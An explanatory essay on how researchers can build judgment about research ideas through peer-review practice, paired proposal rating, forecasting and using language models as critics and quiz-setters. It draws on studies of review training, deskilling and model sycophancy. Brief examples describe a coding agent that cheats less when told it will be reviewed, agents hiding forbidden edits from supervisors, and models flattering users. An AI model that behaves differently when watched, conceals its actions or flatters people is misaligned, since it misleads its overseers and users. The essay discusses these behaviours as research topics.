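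The most encouraging result comes from a much longer course without a control group. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) followed 78 doctoral students in Berlin through about 18 weeks of lectures and workshops. The students practised on manuscripts the *BMJ* was considering at the time. Each student read the manuscript alone and listed possible criticisms, then the group combined their lists and worked on a joint review with a mentor. The mentors were supposed to go over the other reviewers' comments and the journal's decision with the students later, as in the fourth step above.

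Before and after the course, each student reviewed a manuscript alone. Two editors scored the reviews without knowing which came first, and the average rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5. The 95% range for the improvement is roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points. Of the 78 students, 46 did better, 18 stayed the same and 14 did worse. Students may have improved for other reasons in those months, although Rohmann and colleagues think this unlikely because older and more experienced students scored hardly any better at the start. The study also can't show whether the gains lasted.

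The students' confidence in reviewing rose much more, from 2.5 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. So a learner who feels much better at criticism after a few months of practice may have improved only a little.

None of these scores measure whether a reviewer can recognise an important question, and some don't even measure whether the criticisms are correct. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* (Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues, 2024) studied 55 people who each took part in two mentored reviews. The paper acknowledges that its measure of quality didn't check whether the comments were accurate.

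### Does giving feedback improve one's own work?

Lundstrom and Baker tested this in 2009 with 91 students in nine English classes at Brigham Young University, none of whom spoke English as a first language. Forty-five students practised giving feedback on sample essays. The other 46 practised revising the same essays using somebody else's comments. Everyone wrote a timed 30-minute essay at the start of the semester and another at the end.

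The blog post *How does giving comments in peer assessment affect students?* reports that beginners in Lundstrom and Baker's study who gave feedback improved more than those who used it, especially in the organisation and development of their essays. The two groups of intermediate students did not differ significantly. But among intermediate students taking their first English course in the United States, Lundstrom and Baker found an advantage for giving feedback. They assumed these students were new to peer review, but the blogger points out that the students could have encountered it in another country.

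The result for beginners comes from two classes of each kind, so one unusually good teacher could have produced much of it. Lundstrom's 2006 master's thesis, *Teaching Writing Through Peer Revising and Reviewing*, reports a similar pattern, but it has the same design and number of students, so it probably isn't separate evidence. The students who used feedback also never received any on their own essays, and the effect of receiving it is what most people want to know about.

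Cho and MacArthur (2011) randomly assigned physics students to review sample laboratory reports, only read them, or do neither. The students who reviewed the reports later wrote better ones of their own. This suggests that writing criticisms teaches people something that reading alone doesn't.

Wu and Schunn (2021) call the conditions in both experiments somewhat artificial. They add that people usually learn slowly from peer review, with only small effects from a single round. Bart Huisman and colleagues found that students who gave feedback improved their drafts about as much as students who received it.

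The same would plausibly happen with proposals. A learner who has told three other people that their expected finding is too vague to be proved wrong will probably notice when they write "sometimes" in their own proposal. But the students in these experiments already had topics or reports to write about, and they learned to present them better, not to choose better topics. The difference between beginners and intermediate students also suggests that the benefit may run out fairly early.

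### Rating proposals in pairs

Two learners can get more from criticism by rating the same proposals before and after discussing them, as Baig and colleagues had safety researchers do. This version adds a forecast:

1. Choose six short proposals by other people and remove the names.
2. Working alone, rate each from 1 to 5 for the importance of the question and again for the approach. Estimate the chance that its cheapest test will succeed, and write down your main reason.
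3. Discuss the largest differences for about ten minutes each.
4. Rate everything again, alone.
5. Run the cheapest test for at least one proposal.

The partners will probably disagree often. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 AI-generated proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. If scores follow a bell curve, two people whose scores correlate that closely will put a pair of proposals in the same order about 69% of the time.

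Agreement was lower among astronomers applying for time on ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that pairs of applicants who reviewed each other's proposals agreed on the order only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Whether the reviewers were students or senior astronomers made almost no difference, so a learner needn't wait for a senior partner to try this, though a senior partner may know more.

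Panels of ALMA reviewers agreed more, 63 to 71% of the time, after they had discussed the proposals and scored them again. The review *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomised trial in which brief training made grant reviewers' scores more consistent. Neither result shows that the scores became more accurate, since one persuasive or senior reviewer can increase agreement.

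Forecasts made before and after a discussion help show whether it made the partners more accurate or only brought their views closer together. Suppose one partner gives the coding-agent test an 80% chance of success and the other gives it 30%. After talking, they say 75% and 40%. If the test then fails, their squared errors were 0.64 and 0.09 before the discussion and about 0.56 and 0.16 after it. The average stayed at about 0.36, so they agreed more but were no more accurate on average. One case is too few to judge by, but after thirty proposals with tests, the partners could see whether discussion usually improves their forecasts and which of them gives way too easily.

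Partners who still disagree can look for a result that would change one of their ratings. One might say, "If agents hide forbidden edits even when asked directly, I'd raise this from 2 to 4." The other may find that no result would change their rating, because they think supervisors will soon stop reading summaries. The partners then know that they disagree about how AI agents will be used rather than about the experiment. If their ratings nearly always agree on approach but not on importance, more discussion of methods won't help them much.

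### Critics who reject everything

Criticism may train people to find faults at the expense of recognising promising ideas. If one idea in ten is worth pursuing, someone who rejects all ten will be right 90% of the time but miss the good one. They will also have plausible reasons each time, because every early idea has real faults.

The *BMJ* trial gives this worry some support. Between 84% and 92% of reviewers in the trained groups recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. Rejection was arguably correct, since the manuscripts contained nine major errors. But the trial included no sound manuscripts, so we can't tell whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more good work.

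A pair of learners can correct for this by planting mistakes in some method sections, leaving others unchanged, and counting both false alarms and missed errors. With proposals, each person can finish by choosing the one they would spend their own next month on, which forces them to look for strengths. It also helps to write beside each criticism how long the fault would take to fix. "The test set is too small" might take a day to fix, while "nobody would act on the answer" may have no fix.

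### Well-written proposals that fail

Readers judge a proposal partly by how clear and confident it sounds, so a learner who practises on proposals may only get better at writing them. Si and colleagues found in 2025 that a proposal's rating can drop a lot once somebody carries it out, and that the drop is larger when a language model wrote the proposal. Every reader could rate the coding-agent proposal highly, and it could still fail on the first afternoon if the agent never broke the rule.

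To check whether good writing is hiding a weak idea, the learner can ask a partner to rewrite the proposal as five plain lines, one for each commitment, and have a third person rate only those. If the rating drops sharply, the idea was probably weak, or the partner didn't understand it. The learner should also keep every proposal with its ratings and record what happened to the ones they tried. They should sometimes run the quickest test of a proposal nobody liked, because trying only the highest-rated ones won't show whether the ratings predict results. Two hours is usually enough for a draft, and after one round of criticism it makes more sense to run the quickest test than to revise the proposal again.

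## Are language models useful practice partners?

A language model can comment on a learner's tenth draft in about a minute, and few mentors would agree to read that many drafts. Learners can ask it to criticise a proposal, suggest rival explanations for a result, forecast the results of experiments alongside them, or quiz them on papers whose results they haven't seen. Some of these uses require good judgment from the model, and the evidence that models have it is mixed. The models in Baig and colleagues' study did little better than chance at choosing between safety proposals, while the system Wen and colleagues trained on past results was fairly good at predicting which method would win.

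Even good advice from a model can do harm if the learner stops thinking.

### When the help goes away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface. Others used a tutor version that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and other traditional materials.

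Students did better while they had access to GPT-4. But when they later worked without it, those who had practiced with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the control group, apparently because they had used it as a "crutch". The tutor version largely avoided this harm, though that doesn't show that it taught students more than a textbook would.

Adults learning a technical skill also learned less when they had AI help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library and then take a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50%, while those with only documentation and web search scored about 65%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The assistant saved about two minutes out of 25, a difference that could have been due to chance.

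InfoQ (2026) also reports that people who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This fits the idea that learners should do the thinking themselves. But the study had only 52 programmers, and they chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been keener to learn.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse after the help was removed. People who found the puzzles hard probably asked more, which could explain part of the difference. Still, asking a chatbot takes almost no effort, so it may help to make asking slightly harder by requiring people to write their own answer first.

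Observational data also suggest that the effect depends on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. These competitions may select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

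*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which people did the work before a model commented. Reviewers for ICLR 2025 first submitted a complete review. About an hour later, a system of language models commented on roughly half of the reviews, chosen at random. It pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, but it didn't suggest new criticisms.

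Reviewers revised 27% of the reviews that got comments, compared with 9% in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Most reviewers changed nothing, so being selected for feedback lengthened reviews by only 14 words on average.

| What people used | When they got help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 chat for mathematics | Whenever they asked | Grades 17% below the control group once it was gone |
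| GPT-4 tutor giving hints | Whenever they asked | Little of that harm |
| Coding assistant | Whenever they asked | About 50% on a quiz, compared with 65% without it |
| Comments on conference reviews | After they submitted a full review | 27% revised, compared with 9%; no test of later skill |

The comparison favours designs that leave the thinking to the learner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) likewise concludes that an assistant's effect on people's later unassisted ability varies a lot with its design. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback on people's own thinking reduces how much thinking they hand over to an assistant, although this doesn't guarantee that they learn more.

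None of these trials trained people to choose research questions or experiments, so the case for practising research judgment with a model rests on analogy. In all the procedures below, the learner writes down an answer before seeing the model's.

### A critic that approves too much

1. Write down the three flaws in your proposal that worry you most, whether you would run the project, and the chance that its cheapest test will succeed.
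2. Open a new conversation and paste in the proposal without saying who wrote it or what you think of it.
3. Ask for the three most serious flaws and, for each, a test or calculation that would show whether it's real.
4. Mark each criticism as one you already had, one you missed or one that is wrong.
5. Check at least one criticism you missed before revising anything.

It's better to ask a model for a proposal's flaws than for a verdict, because models approve too many bad proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge 1,099 proposals extracted from ICLR submissions, without the results. It counted a proposal as sound if reviewers had given the original paper a high score for soundness, and unsound if the score was low.

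On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, approvals fell to 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. The last two columns of the table show what these rates would mean for a learner if half of their proposals were sound.

| Instruction | Approves sound proposals | Approves unsound proposals | Chance that an approved proposal is sound | Chance that a rejected proposal is unsound |
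|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 74% | 55% | 76% |
| Harsh | 36% | 20% | 65% | 56% |

With the ordinary instruction, a model's approval of a proposal carries almost no information, but a rejection is worth taking seriously. The harsh instruction makes approval slightly more informative, but rejection then carries very little information. Models also respond very differently to the harsh instruction. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate overall.

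The reviewers had seen each paper's results, which might have made the comparison unfair. But when 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing results, the models still approved 65% of the ones the researchers considered unsound. Models newer than those Ho and colleagues tested may do better, but the benchmark leaves out proposals with middling scores, which learners may often write.

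Models are more useful for catching serious mistakes than subtle ones. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, but the model was less sensitive to subtle flaws. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. A learner should therefore ask a person whether a research question is worth answering.

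Models also tend to agree with the user. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favored answers that matched a user's stated beliefs over true ones, and the update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed that a released product can flatter users. A learner can test for this by opening two conversations about the same proposal, calling it promising in one and a waste of time in the other. If the model agrees both times, the learner has reason to ignore its verdict.

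### Ideas that sound better than they work

People make a related mistake when they judge ideas by how plausible they sound. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea for a new way of prompting language models, from either a human expert or a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher worked on the idea for about 100 hours and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored them from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones the ideas had received before anyone tried them.

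| Score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Model ideas before | Model ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

In Si and colleagues' study, scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas once people had tried them (2.0 points overall, compared with 0.6). The final scores didn't differ significantly when each idea was counted once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

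Reviewers of the untested ideas had often assumed that the proposed method would work. They liked one of the model's ideas because native speakers of several languages would judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the results had really improved. Researchers made similar changes to five other model ideas, but leaving out all six didn't change the conclusion. Once reviewers saw the experiments, they also noticed missing comparisons, poor metrics and high computing costs.

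Before rating any idea, a learner can write down which simple method it has to beat, who will label the data and how much computing it needs. The ideas in the study came from a model released in 2024, so ideas from current models may lose less. But a well-written paragraph can still leave out all three of these details.

### Rival explanations

When a result comes in, the learner writes down their explanation, two others that would produce the same numbers, and an experiment that would distinguish between the three. They do this before describing the setup and result to a model and asking it for ten more explanations. They then cross out the ones they already had, choose the new one that would most weaken their conclusion if true, and write down what it predicts before testing it.

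Suppose a coding agent cheats on 30% of its tasks, but on only 12% when the prompt mentions that someone will review its work. The learner thinks the agent behaves better when it expects a review, and lists chance and the longer prompt as other possible explanations. The language model suggests that the agent may have given up on more tasks when told about the review, which would leave it fewer chances to cheat. If the agent finishes every task without the mention of review but only 40% with it, and cheats on 30% of the tasks it finishes in both cases, its overall cheating rate would still fall to 12% (0.3 × 0.4). The learner can check this in a minute by counting the finished tasks.

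For this, a model needs to think of explanations the learner missed. It doesn't need especially good judgment, because the learner can quickly reject bad suggestions. In July 2026, seven models were tested on something similar. They saw the main findings of four recent alignment papers, with the follow-up experiments hidden, and proposed up to 64 experiments each time. One of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, also judged which proposals matched the hidden experiments. It could have favoured its own proposals, though it didn't score especially well.

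Together, the models recovered all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. The five they missed all involved inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for a bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. Stronger models weren't clearly better, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered at least as many experiments as the newer Claude Fable 5 on every paper. Missing an experiment doesn't necessarily show poor judgment, because several of the models' own proposals for the harder paper were reasonable, such as checking whether someone who hadn't seen the training data could discover what triggered the bad behaviour.

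A reader challenged the claim that two of the models had memorised one of the papers. One of those models came out in October 2025, two months before the paper, and the other's training data ended in May 2025. The claim relied on asking the models whether they recognised the paper, which the author conceded was a poor test. Their positive answers were probably hallucinations. The reader suggested giving a model just the title and authors and asking for as many details as it can recall. He didn't think memorisation had affected the results, and was more worried about the small number of papers and of samples from each model.

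*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) let models choose their own experiments. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven new papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. Two of the six, in fresh sessions, also ran the experiments and searched for similar earlier work. Those two and a third model judged the results. By their ratings, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. Of all the experiments, 44% matched obvious follow-ups that the models had listed separately.

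A list of obvious checks is useful to a learner, because forgetting one can ruin a project. An unusual explanation is more likely to come from someone who knows a different part of the field.

### A second forecaster

1. Write down the event, the threshold, your probability and your main reason.
2. Give a model the event and a description of the experiment, but not your forecast. Ask for a probability and a reason.
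3. Write down a revised probability.
4. After the experiment, score your original forecast, the model's and your revision.

Kanke's study supports this use fairly well. Each model gave a probability that its own experiments would pass a threshold it had set in advance. These forecasts had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always giving the base rate. Fresh copies of the models that saw only the paper and a short description of each experiment did about as well, which suggests that a clear paragraph gives a model most of the information it needs to make a forecast. The average of all six models' forecasts scored 0.179.

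Rerunning the experiment's code settled each forecast, so these scores depend less on models' opinions than the ratings of soundness and value do. But models also designed the experiments, and they may find these easier to predict than experiments designed by people. Elsewhere, on questions about fine-tuning and misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were worse than always giving the base rate. A learner should score a model on 20 or 30 forecasts before relying heavily on its forecasts.

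Averaging two forecasts helps when they differ. If the learner says a and the model says b, the squared error of the average is

(the learner's squared error + the model's squared error) / 2 − (a − b)² / 4

Suppose the learner's forecast for an event is 0.8, the model's is 0.4, and the event doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, but the average forecast of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.36. Averaging the forecasts is useful when deciding which experiments to run, but it doesn't improve the learner's judgment. Learners need to track the forecasts they made before averaging to see whether they are improving.

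The models were less impressive at choosing between experiments. Each model ranked its five proposals, and its top choice was the one the panel valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. That was only 3 percentage points better than picking the experiment the model had written first, with a 95% range from −8 to 15. Models that ranked someone else's list also ranked the first experiment listed highest 39% of the time. A learner who asks a model to rank ideas should therefore shuffle the list and ask again.

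An experiment can also miss its threshold and still be informative. Four of the proposals tested the hypothesis that a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. The three with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, and the one with a threshold of 8 failed. It makes sense to record whether a result supports the hypothesis as well as whether it met the threshold.

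### An examiner with the answers hidden

The examiner's role depends least on a model's judgment, because the answers come from a published paper.

1. Choose a recent paper you haven't read and give it to a model.
2. Ask for the hypothesis and planned experiments without any results, then five questions about how the experiments came out. Have the model put the answers in a separate file.
3. Answer each question with a probability and a reason.
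4. Open the file and check the answers against the paper.

Ho and colleagues used a prompt like this to build their benchmark. They instructed the model to stay close to the paper's wording, leave out all numbers from the results, avoid phrases such as "we show" and omit anything uncertain. They then had another model break each proposal into separate claims and search the paper for passages that supported them. They kept a proposal if at least 70% of its claims passed this check, so a learner who uses the same method should expect some errors.

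Questions can also give away the answers. "Why did the method fail on long documents?" reveals that it failed, so a better question is "On which of these four datasets did it do worst?" To catch such clues, the learner can have a second model take the quiz without seeing the paper. If it does much better than chance, either the questions contain clues or the model has memorized the paper, which is another reason to choose a recent one.

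For example, a quiz might describe an experiment in which AI agents look for ways to make a small model less sycophantic. Half of the runs start with an idea from an experienced safety researcher, and in the other half the agents choose their own starting point. The learner would then predict which half does better.

### Thirty ideas from researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten measurable alignment failures, including sycophancy and deception. For each failure, five agents worked for up to 48 hours, searching the literature, proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and sharing the scores. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the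 best human idea on all seven.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from each score and try again while the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods. Even if they were all equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would be expected to score more than two and a half standard deviations above average. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be expected to score about one standard deviation above average.

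The agents searched well when a benchmark scored every attempt, which takes less judgment than choosing well before any results come in. Human starting ideas may have added little because the agents could drop a poor direction after a few tries. A learner who can test 150 methods in two days should probably do that instead of agonising over which to try first. Their judgment matters more for deciding which failure to study and whether the benchmark captures it, and people had made both of those decisions for the agents.

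### Will learners who use the same model think alike?

If many researchers practise against one model, they may learn to notice the same flaws and like the same ideas. The evidence here shows only that models' responses are similar, not that practising with them makes people think alike. For one of the papers in Kanke's study, the four larger models each worked once alone and once as a team, and all eight attempts began with the same experiment. Rankings also agreed more between models from the same company than between models from different companies. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one approach, and 95% of those for power seeking used another.

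Researchers with similar judgment are more likely to all miss the same flaw. If five researchers each have a 50% chance of missing it, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they rely only on a list of criticisms from one model that also has a 50% chance of missing it, all five will miss it half the time.

Agreement can also rise for a good reason. If five people learn from a model to compare every new method with a simple baseline, their opinions will become more alike and more accurate. To check whether this is happening, a group could have each member and the model rank the same ten proposals separately, then rank ten new ones after three months of practice. If the members' rankings have moved closer to each other and to the model's, the group can run the quickest test of each of the twenty proposals and see whether the members' later rankings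 predicted the results better than their earlier ones.

Writing an answer before reading the model's should preserve some variety, because the learner has a record of what they thought before the model influenced them. Members of a group can also use models from different companies, or one person can work only with a human partner. When a learner changes their mind after reading a model's answer, they can write down which fact or argument persuaded them. If they can't name one, they should keep their original answer until they have a result.
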